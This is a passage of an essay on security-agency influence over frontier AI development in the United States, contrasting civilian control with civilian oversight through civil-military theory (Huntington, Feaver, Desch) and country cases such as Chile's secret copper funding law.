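# Security-agency influence over frontier AI development and the erosion of civilian oversight

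## Civilian control, civilian oversight and the bodies involved

Governments increasingly rely on their military and intelligence services to test, buy and sometimes restrict the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In the United States, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, has been responsible since June 2026 for deciding which AI models are dangerous enough as hacking tools to count as "covered frontier models". The White House assigned this role in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director consults several civilian officials and applies a classified benchmark, or set of tests. A developer can decline to hand over its model for early inspection, but Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that it cannot opt out of the designation.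 Officials may also choose not to tell the developer the result.

The NSA's director is a serving general who answers to a civilian secretary of defense and ultimately to an elected president. This formal civilian control doesn't guarantee that legislators, judges or the public can find out whether the director has judged well.

### Control and oversight

Civilian control means that elected civilians and the officials they appoint have final authority over security policy and security agencies. *An Essay on Civilian Control of the Military* (Kohn, 1997) holds that, in principle, civilians make or approve every government decision about security, and officers decide only what civilians have delegated to them. In practice, officers gained autonomy as war became too complicated for amateurs to run. Kohn concluded that civilian control is "not a fact but a process", measured by weighing the influence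 of officers against that of civilians. The absence of coups is therefore weak evidence of civilian control. *Beyond the fallacy of coup-ism*, an article on emerging democracies, criticizes much of the research for overlooking the many quieter ways officers can constrain elected leaders.

Civilian oversight is the ability of legislatures, courts, inspectors, non-security agencies and the public to see, question and correct what is done. The overseers' tasks listed in *Intelligence Oversight*, a guide from DCAF, a Geneva centre on the governance of security services, include judging how well the executive controls the agencies. A minister who supervises a spy service is therefore also subject to oversight. The European Union report *Surveillance by intelligence services* likewise treats executive control as, strictly speaking, outside the oversight system because it is not independent.

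Civilian control can hold while civilian oversight fails, most simply when a president directs an agency in secret. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and the matter stayed secret for months. VandeHei also reported that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He named no sources for this, and he thought the government's handling of the encryption problem sensible. If his account is right, civilian control was intact because a civilian administration made the decisions, but the public could not question restrictions it did not know about. VandeHei did not say whether any congressional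 committee received a briefing.

American writers often use "civilian control" to mean both control and oversight. *To Support and Defend* (2022), an open letter in War on the Rocks from eight former secretaries of defense and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes civilian control as shared by all three branches of government. The president commands the military, Congress funds it and can compel testimony, and judges can declare an order illegal, which obliges the military to refuse it. This usage has a long history. According to *Mightier Than the Sword*, the country's founders split authority over the military among civilian offices because they feared power-hungry civilians as well as soldiers.

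Civilian control and civilian oversight are still worth separating, since more of one can mean less of the other. The book chapter *Civilian Control of the Military* argues that an assertive Congress is a constitutional check on the president but is likely to dilute executive authority and so weaken civilian control. Kohn saw a related danger, that officers learn to play one set of civilians off against another. He nevertheless wanted the military to answer to the whole structure of government, because accountability to a legislature forces public discussion of budgets and mistakes. He also observed that a country can have civilian control without democracy, but not the reverse.

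### Why security agencies want frontier models

A security agency is a military, intelligence or internal-security body of the state. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months as better ones appear. The executive order's "covered frontier model" is a narrower, legal category based only on cyber capabilities. A defence-linked firm is a company whose revenue, access or legal position depends substantially on security agencies. Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software, is a clear example. MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir’s LoSapio to Lead CISA* lists defence, intelligence and homeland security among the company's lines of federal work. A company that began with ordinary customers can gradually become defence-linked as its government contracts grow or as its freedom to release a product comes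 to depend on an agency's decision.

Much of the recent urgency comes from AI's ability to find software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to vetted partners because it was so good at finding them. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reports that Mythos found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws across roughly 50 partners. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had found there. An agency can use such findings to patch systems or to break into them, so one with both missions has two reasons to want the model early. In AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an unnamed official said that Mythos had identified weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems within hours during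 a joint test with intelligence agencies. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

Other uses are less new. Intelligence services collect far more text, speech and imagery than their analysts can read, and a model can translate, summarise and search it. Military staffs choose targets by matching images against intelligence reports, and software can speed up this slow work. Officials also want to test models before release, because a model that could coach someone through making a pathogen or a nuclear device would itself be a hazard. In November 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced joint testing across nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and conventional military domains by a taskforce that included the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories.

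The agencies need private developers for all of this. There is no public sign that any security agency has built a model of this class. Semafor's *View* column on the government's testing plans judged that the private sector has far more AI safety research and knowledge than government, and that the plans' real use was to give officials advance notice of what was coming. The test of classified systems ran through Anthropic's programme for vetted partners. In August 2026 a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to the headline of *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), but the testing programme is voluntary, so the agency has to ask developers for access.

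Developers are also vulnerable to government orders. In June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models. AP reported that Anthropic thought the order unwarranted but complied by switching the models off for every customer.

### Who does what in the United States

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the main buyer of military technology and writes the rules for autonomous weapons. A civilian secretary leads the department. Operational orders go from the president to the secretary and then to the officers who head the combatant commands.

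The NSA is part of the Defense Department. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, also heads US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in cyberspace. These are the only two bodies described here that are led by a serving officer. The usual argument for giving the NSA such a large role in AI is its competence. VandeHei called it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team top models, which means attacking them deliberately to find weaknesses. That may be too strong. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government work, credits the NSA with some of the deepest cyber talent in government, but it also names the Energy Department's national laboratories as a plausible place for classified evaluations, since they have a large scientific workforce and have done such work before.

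The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and is the president's principal intelligence adviser. Jay Clayton, who took the post in August 2026, is a civilian. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes him as a corporate lawyer who later chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and served as a federal prosecutor. In October Trump also put him in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that coordinates federal AI policy ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and that it reports to the president and his chief of staff. The person coordinating AI policy across the government is therefore a civilian whose main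 job is to lead the intelligence community, and whether this counts as civilian control depends on whether "civilian" describes the person or the institution.

The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, is a civilian who advises the president on cybersecurity from an office of a few dozen people. Horizon cites reports that his office drafted much of the June order.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of infrastructure such as power grids and water systems protect theirs. It is a civilian-led agency within the Department of Homeland Security, but it has had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025. Its workforce has shrunk by nearly 1,000 employees since then, and MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* reported that the administration wants to cut another 867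 positions and $385 million. Trump's nominee for director, Michael LoSapio, is a Palantir executive.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the Commerce Department. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In July, Mullick (2026) reported in *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief* that Chris Fall had resigned as director after three months and that Raman would take over. In November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre still had no permanent leader, had a budget of $10 million a year (about an eighth of its British counterpart's) and had stopped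 publishing its research.

CAISI is part of Commerce, a civilian department, and could serve as a counterweight to the NSA if it is independent. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. The move would tighten civilian control over testing by putting the president's own staff in charge of it. Critics quoted by ABC News feared that it would also let political officials alter or mute findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more prominence and money.

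Congress works mostly through committees. The intelligence committees of the House and Senate receive secret briefings, the armed services committees write the annual defence bill, and the appropriations committees decide funding. Senate committees also question nominees, sometimes briefly. CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing* reported that LoSapio's hearing, which he shared with other nominees, lasted under an hour.

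The committees' weak point is information, for which they depend heavily on the services they oversee, according to GSDRC's *Controlling and overseeing intelligence services in democratic states*. The Mythos test is an example. Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a public hearing in June that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and gave General Rudd as his source. His claim is much stronger than the AP official's version. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted that no agency had publicly confirmed it. Outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth.

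Inspectors general work inside the agencies, where they audit programmes and investigate complaints. They have access to secret files and report to both the head of the agency and Congress. They are civilians in the relevant departments, and the president can remove them.

### How classification works

Classification restricts access to information that officials expect would harm national security if disclosed. Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, set three levels (confidential, secret and top secret) based on how severe the harm would be. To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance at the right level and a "need to know", meaning their work requires it. Members of Congress get access by virtue of their elected office, but their aides need clearances. The rules forbid both from repeating in public what they have read. The Freedom of Information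 Act, which lets anyone request federal records, exempts properly classified material. Judges can inspect this material in private, but they tend to defer to the agency's view of the danger.

So classification does not abolish oversight. It confines it to a small number of people who cannot easily tell anyone else what they found.

Even the company that built an AI model may have no way to dispute the government's assessment of it. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense of "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticised the combination of a secret benchmark and a final decision by the NSA director. Because the order itself is public, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*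 could list each agency's tasks and deadlines, but the order does not include the tests or the threshold.

Some of this secrecy is defensible, because publishing a hacking test would show adversaries what the government can and cannot detect. Secrecy is harder to defend for the rest of the process. Semafor's columnist, who was fairly relaxed about the matter, still remarked that nobody approves medicines or checks car safety by secret methods. The White House does not plan to publish even the details of its testing framework.

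### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Secrecy also limits what anyone can know about the subject, and the available evidence varies widely in kind. Political theory can explain how a government loses control of its agencies and what the signs would be, but it does not show that any of these mechanisms is at work now. Comparisons between countries and the histories of atomic energy and cryptography record what followed when armies or intelligence services gained power over policy or a field of research, but a coup-prone state or a bomb programme may resemble a commercial AI laboratory only loosely.

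Executive orders and memoranda are good evidence of who holds formal power, but learning how they use it requires reporting on particular cases, much of which relies on unnamed officials. Budgets, contracts and the movement of staff between agencies and firms help quantify dependence, although a large contract doesn't by itself show which side has more power. The acts of Congress, the courts and inspectors come closest to a direct measure of oversight, because one can see who asked, what they received and whether anything changed. Scenario studies work through how a state-run AI project, or an AI-assisted seizure of power, might unfold. They can expose a gap in the safeguards but don't establish how likely anyone is to exploit it.

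## Theories of how governments lose or keep control of security agencies

Nearly all the theory on this subject was first developed about armies. Its long-standing problem is how to have a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask and obedient enough to do only what they authorise, a formulation that *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) takes from the political scientist Peter Feaver. An intelligence agency that tests AI models poses a milder version of this problem, since nobody expects it to stage a coup. But it knows more about its work than the people who give it instructions, and the later theories deal mostly with this gap in knowledge.

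### Trusting the profession

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) is still the book American officers learn from. Huntington distinguished two ways of keeping soldiers obedient. Under objective control, civilians give officers autonomy within a clearly bounded military sphere, and officers stay out of politics and obey on everything else. Under subjective control, civilians draw the military into their own politics and try to make it resemble themselves. Huntington preferred objective control because he thought it left an army politically weak but militarily strong. Objective control relies on professional identity. Officers who see themselves as experts in the "management of violence" serve whichever government is legitimate and carry out its decisions even against their own military judgement.

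Critics have long suspected that Huntington's argument is circular. *Agency Theory*, a paper on civil-military relations in Africa, points out that he defined professional officers partly by their willingness to obey civilians, then used professionalism to explain why they obey. The paper suggests avoiding this problem by treating objective control as a bargain in which officers obey in return for autonomy. On that reading, though, incentives explain much of the obedience that Huntington attributed to professional identity.

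Huntington also wrongly predicted that a liberal society under a lasting Soviet threat would come into conflict with its military unless it became more conservative. Feaver replied that American society grew more individualistic during the Cold War and expanded civil rights. Sulmasy and Yoo (2007), in *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military*, add that conflicts between civilians and officers increased after the Soviet threat ended, although Huntington's argument implied that they should have eased.

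The best-known objection concerns the boundary between the two spheres. *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), a study of Huntington's influence by the political scientist Brooks, opens with President Obama's 2009 review of strategy in Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal pressed for more troops, and later explained that as a "technician" he had needed them to meet his operational objectives. Brooks thought this showed a very narrow view of an officer's duty to help a war succeed politically. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2025) criticizes officers for taking Huntington to mean that they should have complete independence once fighting begins. Eliot Cohen, a historian of strategy, countered that idea by describing wartime leaders such as Lincoln and Churchill who involved themselves in operational detail with good results. Blankshain notes that Cohen selected his cases, so they show that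 civilian involvement can help, but not that it usually does.

AI testing has the same boundary problem. How well a model must hack before it counts as dangerous affects which companies come under government scrutiny and how much risk the public carries. Those are political choices, but under objective control the NSA would set the threshold, because it looks like a technical question.

The sociologist Morris Janowitz doubted that the military and civilian spheres could stay separate. In a passage that Air & Space Forces Magazine reprinted from an earlier study, he argued that complicated weapons forced the armed services to rely on civilian-minded technicians, while officers' technical knowledge drew them into matters once left to politicians. He also argued that the services had once merely resisted inventions, but that their own demand for new technology now shaped industry. He thought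 the two spheres would not fully merge, because an organisation that prepares for combat needs military authority.

In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), Janowitz proposed bringing officers closer to civilian society so that they would share its values and understand the political effects of their actions. A West Point speaker in the Clements Center's *Panel Remarks* (2020) quotes his ideal of a constabulary force, "continuously prepared to act, committed to the minimum use of force". Feaver objected that Janowitz, like Huntington, never explained how civilians get officers to carry out their wishes from day to day. Janowitz and Huntington both relied on the officer's conscience. Conscience may well restrain people in a secret agency, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

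### Threats at home and abroad

Michael Desch wanted to know why professionalism and civilian unity are strong at some times and weak at others. His answer, in *Civilian Control of the Military* (1999), was the kind of threat a country faces. A foreign threat tends to bring experienced civilians to power, unite them and turn the army's attention outward. A domestic threat divides civilians, tempts their factions to court the soldiers and turns the army inward. The worst domestic threats are those that officers see as aimed at the military itself, whether at its budget, its autonomy, its cohesion or, most serious of all, its survival. Desch expected the following levels of civilian control:

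| | High external threat | Low external threat |
|---|---|---|
| High internal threat | Poor | Worst |
| Low internal threat | Good | Mixed |

When external and internal threats are both high or both low, the threats alone do not determine how strong civilian control is. Desch thought that military doctrine matters more in these cases, and that missions directed abroad help civilians keep control.

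Harold Lasswell, an earlier political scientist, had predicted nearly the reverse. He feared that a long international crisis would produce a "garrison state" in which generals pushed civilians aside. The American record fits Desch's view better. Desch found few serious problems between President Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 and the end of the Cold War, and more conflict afterwards. But Richard Kohn blamed part of the later conflict on reforms of the 1980s that had made the military leadership more united.

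Desch measured control by taking issues on which civilians and officers disagreed and asking who prevailed. The test is sensible, and he admitted some of its weaknesses, such as compromises that conceal a victory for one side. But it misses cases where no dispute arises because civilians never learn that they had a choice, and it does not measure oversight. Civilians who unite in a crisis may command their agencies firmly while asking few questions in public, so Lasswell's fear could be partly right about oversight even if it proves wrong about control.

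Desch's argument implies that rivalry with a foreign power should keep security agencies obedient, and that turning the AI models used in that rivalry on a domestic enemy would be more dangerous. But much depends on how people perceive the threat. Desch accepted that in peacetime they often disagree about what it is, and most of the dangers officials attribute to AI are still open to such disagreement.

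### Watching and punishing

Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) applied a model economists had used to study firms to civil-military relations. In that model, a principal (such as an employer) delegates a task to an agent (such as an employee), who usually knows more about it and may want something different. Feaver treated elected civilians as the principal and the military as the agent, and asked when the agent does what the principal wants ("working") and when it follows its own preferences ("shirking"). By this definition, a general who puts great effort into a policy the president rejected is shirking.

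Civilians care about who decides as well as about results, so Feaver's test of whether officers are working includes whether civilians make the important decisions and choose which ones to leave to officers. Officers value honour, prefer some policies to others, and want autonomy. Civilians cannot fully observe what officers do with delegated power, a problem economists call moral hazard. They also cannot be sure in advance which candidates for promotion will obey, which is adverse selection. Feaver found it at least plausible that a temperament suited to the battlefield makes for a difficult subordinate.

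In Feaver's model, civilians first choose how closely to monitor the agent, weighing the burden of monitoring against how far they expect the agent's wishes to differ from theirs. The agent then decides whether to comply, based on what it could gain by disobeying and whether it expects civilians to find out and punish it. If civilians do find out, they decide whether to punish it. Unlike most economic models, Feaver's does not assume that they will, because it is harder to punish people who command armed force and enjoy public respect.

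Civilians have several ways to monitor security agencies. They can narrow what they delegate, promise more autonomy to an agency that behaves well, or screen the people they promote. They can rely on "fire alarms", meaning outsiders such as journalists, think tanks and rival services who have their own reasons to watch. They can also run "police patrols", meaning their own audits, hearings and compulsory reports. As a last resort, they can take back the delegated power. Their punishments include tighter monitoring, budget cuts, dismissal, military justice and informal rebukes.

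Sulmasy and Yoo put the agent's decision into a simple condition. Write *b* for what the agency gains by deviating, *p* for the chance that civilians both detect and punish the deviation, and *c* for what the punishment would cost the agency. The agency deviates when

*b* > *p* × *c*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* is 10 and *c* is 40. If *p* is 0.4, the expected punishment is 16, which exceeds the gain, so the agency complies. If *p* is 0.1, the expected punishment is only 4, so the agency deviates. The tipping point is a *p* of 0.25. Suppose *p* fell because officials classified the programme, so that journalists and outside experts could no longer raise an alarm. Secrecy alone would then have changed the outcome, since the agency's aims and the penalty stayed the same. With *p* still at 0.1, civilians would have to raise *c* from 40 to more than 100 to restore compliance.

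Monitoring alone is not enough, because *p* combines detection with punishment. Civilians who discover four in five deviations but punish only one in eight of those are back at a *p* of 0.1. Sulmasy and Yoo argue that something like this happened in the 1990s. Communications technology gave civilians a close view of operations, and they picked bombing targets during the Kosovo campaign, but President Clinton was too weak politically to punish well-known officers such as General Colin Powell. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) examines the neglected question of when civilians do punish, comparing Powell's resistance to Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly with MacArthur's insubordination under Truman.

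Close monitoring also has drawbacks. Blankshain describes Brooks's study of planning for the aftermath of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Civilians were firmly in charge, but the way they enforced compliance cut short discussion with the officers and narrowed the range of views they heard. New technology may also change how agents respond to monitoring. Coletta and Feaver argued in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* (2006) that officers who see their autonomy disappearing will bargain harder over the resources a president commits to a crisis.

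Officers who deviate from what civilian leaders want usually do so without openly refusing an order. They can leak information, delay, or exaggerate the troops and time a mission needs. They can also narrow civilians' choices. After the Vietnam War, the military came to rely more on reservists. Feaver argued that this made it hard for presidents to fight abroad without calling up reservists and winning broad public support first. An agency that tests AI could similarly narrow a president's choices by overstating a model's dangers or by designing a test that only its preferred policy would satisfy.

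The most familiar criticism of Feaver's theory is that people often obey when nobody is watching. *Principled Agents* (2017), an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, adds the culture of each armed service to the theory. Feaver had already included honour among the agent's preferences, which reduces *b* in his formula. That answers the criticism but makes the theory harder to test, because an analyst can adjust *b* afterwards to fit almost any behaviour. A fair test needs evidence of what the agency wanted before it acted.

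Desch had also thought that earlier principal-agent work offered more a framework than a theory, and that it ought to predict constant tension, when tension in fact rises and falls. Feaver's version answers the second objection reasonably well, because preferences and the odds of punishment vary. Desch also doubted that the approach would work beyond the United States, and Feaver limited his theory to countries where soldiers accept civilians' right to punish them. *Agency Theory* argues that this is too cautious and that weak governments can gain leverage from regional bodies such as the African Union.

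A harder question is who the principal is. Feaver wrote that "in a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong", but civilians often disagree with one another. Sulmasy and Yoo, who had a stake in the argument as a former Justice Department lawyer in President George W. Bush's administration, applied the model to military lawyers who opposed Bush's military commissions for terrorism suspects. In 2006 the Supreme Court held the commissions unlawful. When the administration asked Congress to authorise a new version, senior military lawyers testified that withholding classified evidence from defendants would be wrong. From the president's side this was resistance to civilian policy, but it also gave Congress expert testimony that the administration would rather it had not heard. Such testimony can weaken a president's control of the military while strengthening congressional oversight.

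An agent also has more freedom to act when its principals are divided. Deborah Avant, another political scientist, argued that British civilians control their military more effectively than American civilians control theirs, because a parliamentary system joins the executive to the legislature. Huntington's *Civilian Control and the Constitution* (reprinted in 2012) had already made the stronger argument that the American constitution obstructs civilian control in its modern sense.

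### Securitisation, capture and lock-in

Feaver's formula does not explain why detection or punishment would become less likely. Three ideas from outside military studies help explain it.

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde used the term "securitisation" for the process by which an issue comes to count as a security matter. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the existence of something people value, and that ordinary procedure is too slow to deal with it. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, officials can do things that would otherwise meet resistance, such as keeping secrets or skipping debate. After a while nobody has to repeat the argument; the three scholars remarked that in the Netherlands, just mentioning dikes invokes urgency.

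A government that treats an AI model as a commercial product would normally regulate it through a civilian department, with published rules and appeals to the courts. If officials persuade others that the same model is a cyber weapon, classified testing by an intelligence agency seems natural. Fewer people can then detect a mistake, which lowers *p*.

Critics say the theory is vague about whose acceptance counts. For AI, the audience could be the public, a congressional committee or a dozen officials in a closed meeting, with very different implications for oversight. Didier Bigo, a scholar of policing and surveillance, argued that security professionals extend their reach mainly through routine work, such as building databases and ranking risks, rather than through dramatic declarations. His account may suit AI better, because testing agreements and purchases accumulate without much public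 argument, though neither account provides a way to tell whether a threat is real.

Capture matters later, when someone has detected a problem and must decide how to respond. It occurs when a public body comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to supervise. The classic explanation, from the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), is that an industry has much more at stake in its own regulation than any one member of the public does, so only the industry organises. Regulators may also depend on the industry for information and future jobs. Where the work is secret, a developer might capture the agency that tests its models, and an agency might capture a legislative committee that hears from hardly anyone else.

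Capture is much easier to allege than to prove, because an overseer who has studied an agency's programme and honestly approves of it behaves much like a captured one. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore asked for evidence that policy had moved away from the public interest and that the industry had pushed it there. Classified programmes rarely yield such evidence, which is a reason for caution both in alleging capture and in ruling it out.

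Vendor lock-in makes it hard for a government to punish a supplier, because the government cannot leave without unacceptable cost or delay. Oliver Williamson, in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), explained how this happens even after fair competition. Many firms may bid for a contract, but the winner then learns the buyer's needs, and the buyer invests in equipment and training that fit only the winner's product. With AI, those investments might include security approval for classified networks and software built around one model. If changing suppliers would cost an agency a hypothetical $30 million, the supplier could worsen its terms by almost that amount before the agency would gain by leaving.

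Frontier models may be less prone to lock-in than warships, because an agency can pay for two models at once, compare them and switch as the technical lead changes. Lock-in is more likely to come from the surrounding software, approvals and trained staff than from the model itself. A firm can also become dependent on security agencies if it earns so much from them that it cannot risk offending them.

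### Private developers and willing presidents

These theories fit AI developers poorly. Huntington and Janowitz relied on an ethic of service that soldiers absorb over a career. Engineers at a private laboratory have no such duty to the government, and conscientious ones may feel obliged to refuse some of its requests. Janowitz observed that the military respected engineers highly but rejected them as its professional model. Desch's test also works poorly, because a dispute between a company and a defence secretary has civilians on both sides.

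Feaver's model fits better once a contract exists, because a contractor can shirk much as an employee can. Before that, the company is not the government's agent. It has investors and other customers, and it can sue. If it rejects the government's terms, it is bargaining, not disobeying. The government may still have power over the company, as the June order to Anthropic showed, but that power comes from regulation, not from a delegated task.

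Private developers also lengthen the chain of delegation. Blankshain describes a democracy as a nested arrangement in which the public delegates to a government, which delegates to a military. With AI, the agency delegates again, to a firm that may understand the model better than anyone in government. If the firm conceals a weakness, the agency can unknowingly misinform the president and Congress. But a developer that can see how an agency uses its model may also serve as a fire alarm, alerting overseers to misuse, because it has its own reputation to protect.

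Agency theory's larger weakness is its assumption that the principal wants to know what the agent is doing. A president may prefer that nobody looks closely. Brooks wrote in 2020 that Donald Trump had given commanders remarkable operational autonomy and approved a significant reduction in transparency about American armed conflicts. The Strategy Bridge's *We Want It, What Is It?* extends the American founders' fear of power-hungry civilians to intelligence and security services that answer to a dictatorial figure. Huntington saw a similar danger in subjective control, which he described as a way for one civilian group to gain power at the expense of others.

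If the president and the agency in the illustrative example want exactly the same thing, the agency gains nothing by deviating from the president's wishes, and civilian control looks perfect. But if Congress is the principal, the president and the agency become joint agents. The president decides much of what is secret, so he can lower *p* from 0.4 to 0.1 by himself.

### Predictions

Taken together, these theories yield several expectations that evidence could contradict.

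1. Civilian control weakens where only the agency has the expertise. If another laboratory can repeat the NSA's tests, civilian officials should overrule the NSA more often than when they have only its word. The informative cases are those where the two sides are known to have wanted different things, since a lack of conflict may simply mean agreement.

2. Secrecy damages oversight sooner than it damages control. When officials move a programme into classified channels, corrections by legislators, courts and journalists should become rarer even while the agency goes on obeying the president. If secret programmes receive as much correction as comparable open ones, this is wrong.

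3. Foreign rivalry keeps agencies obedient, and domestic missions loosen control. This is Desch's view applied to AI. Lasswell would expect a long international crisis to shift power towards the agencies, so the two can be tested against each other.

4. Agencies gain freedom when civilians are divided. If the president and Congress disagree about AI, an agency should favour the branch closer to its own view and be slow to carry out instructions it dislikes.

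5. Governments are lenient towards suppliers they cannot replace. Officials should enforce a contract more strictly against a developer with close competitors than against one whose model has no substitute. A government that punished an irreplaceable supplier anyway, at heavy cost to its own agencies, would count against the theory of lock-in.

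## Country cases and cross-national data on military influence

Testing such expectations in other countries requires a measure of civilian control, and for decades political scientists had no good one. They counted coups and mutinies, which are easy to see. Obedience is harder to interpret, partly because civilians may have weakened an order beforehand so that the generals would accept it. In a review of *Routes to Reform*, Grewal (2024) argues that recognising real deference takes detailed research on each country.

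### Five areas of decision

*Beyond the fallacy of coup-ism*, which Aurel Croissant, David Kuehn and two colleagues published in 2010, treats civilian control as a question of who holds decision-making power. It divides the decisions into five areas:

- Leadership selection: whether officers hold political office or control who gets it.
- Public policy: how much say the military has over matters other than security and defence.
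- Internal security: who directs operations inside the country, and how far soldiers take part in them.
- National defence: whether civilians devise defence policy and make the final decisions on it.
- Military organisation: whether civilians settle doctrine, officer education, procurement and promotions.

With this division, a researcher can describe a country whose officers have left politics but still choose their own weapons and promote one another. But all five areas concern control, and none covers whether a court or an auditor can find out what the decision-makers did. A country whose president settled every military question alone and in secret could therefore score well in all five.

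### What the cross-national studies found

Kuehn and Croissant applied the scheme in their book *Routes to Reform* (2023), which scores 66 democracies from the "third wave" of democratisation between 1974 and 2010. They found that new democracies had generally done well at removing officers from political office and from general public policy. Progress on internal security, defence policy and military organisation was slower, and some countries made none.

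Kuehn and Croissant attribute success to "robust" strategies: punishing violators, playing military factions off against each other, and building ways to monitor the armed forces. Weaker strategies include teaching officers democratic values, promoting sympathetic officers and giving the military what it wants. They tested eleven conditions that might allow a government to be tougher, including foreign threats, domestic threats and the military's role in the transition to democracy. Only a strong civil society and economic development were statistically significant. As Grewal points out, the statistical analysis didn't measure the strategies, so the evidence for their effect comes from six case studies. The sample also leaves out democracies that lasted only a year or two. Armies with a habit of intervening probably destroyed some of these, so the analysis probably understates the harm of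 inheriting such an army.

The finding most relevant to AI is about elected leaders who dismantle democracy themselves. Kuehn and Croissant compared militaries that helped such leaders with militaries that stood aside. Those that helped tended to be under higher civilian control and were more likely to have a role in internal security. Grewal had made a similar argument in a book, that an obedient army is more likely to obey an order to shut down parliament. The data contain only 18 democratic breakdowns of all kinds, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, it fits the distinction between control and oversight better than most other work in the field.

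Kenwick (2020), in *Self-reinforcing civilian control*, asked whether civilian control of the military strengthens with age. Civilian control can't be observed directly, so he used a latent variable model, which estimates a hidden quantity from several visible indicators, to produce yearly estimates for every country from 1945 to 2010. He expected that after a country adopts civilian institutions, officers would gradually come to share a norm that civilians should rule, and senior commanders would learn that a challenge would probably fail. The estimates supported him, but the effect builds gradually over several decades.

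This result is reassuring about the United States, where civilian rule is long established, but less so about any particular policy. Kenwick studies civilian dominance of politics as a whole, and an officer can firmly believe in that while holding wide power over a technical field that politicians have not yet learned to supervise.

Averages also hide how a government loses a particular power and how it regains it. Each of the five countries below shows one route. This section includes them because the mechanism is easy to see in them, so they are not evidence of how common each route is.

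### Chile: a fixed share of copper exports

For 61 years Chile's armed forces had an income that Congress did not vote on. A naval confrontation with Argentina over the islet of Snipe led to a 1958 law that taxed copper profits at 15% to buy and maintain weapons. *La paralización del mecanismo de financiamiento de las capacidades estratégicas* (Carrasco Astudillo, 2025), a legal article sympathetic to the armed forces' need for stable funding, recounts that disputes over military funding continued after the tax was introduced. President Eduardo Frei Montalva's government withheld about $69 million of the revenue between 1965 and 1970, and in 1969 General Roberto Viaux barricaded himself in with the Tacna regiment to demand better funding.

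The dictatorship of Augusto Pinochet, which ruled from 1973 to 1990, made the income much harder to withhold. The final version of the law gave the armed forces 10% of the foreign sales of Codelco, the state copper company, with a guaranteed minimum of $180 million a year that rose with American wholesale prices. If copper earned less, the treasury had to make up the difference. The law was secret, and Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 20.977* (2016), in which the official gazette eventually published the text, shows that the drafters also shielded the money from scrutiny. The treasury split it equally among the army, navy and air force and kept it in secret accounts. The decrees that spent it skipped the usual legal review by the Comptroller General, the state auditor. The Comptroller could inspect the funds only in secret, and the money did not appear in the national accounts.

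Chile's civilian ministers kept their formal role in approving the spending, but Congress did not. According to Carrasco Astudillo, the finance and defence ministers approved it by decree. Researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimate that roughly a quarter of Chile's military spending came from the copper money, which did not go through congressional approval. The forces also had influence over Codelco, the source of the money. Mining Journal's *Codelco military funding change gets closer* reported that they nominated a member of its board.

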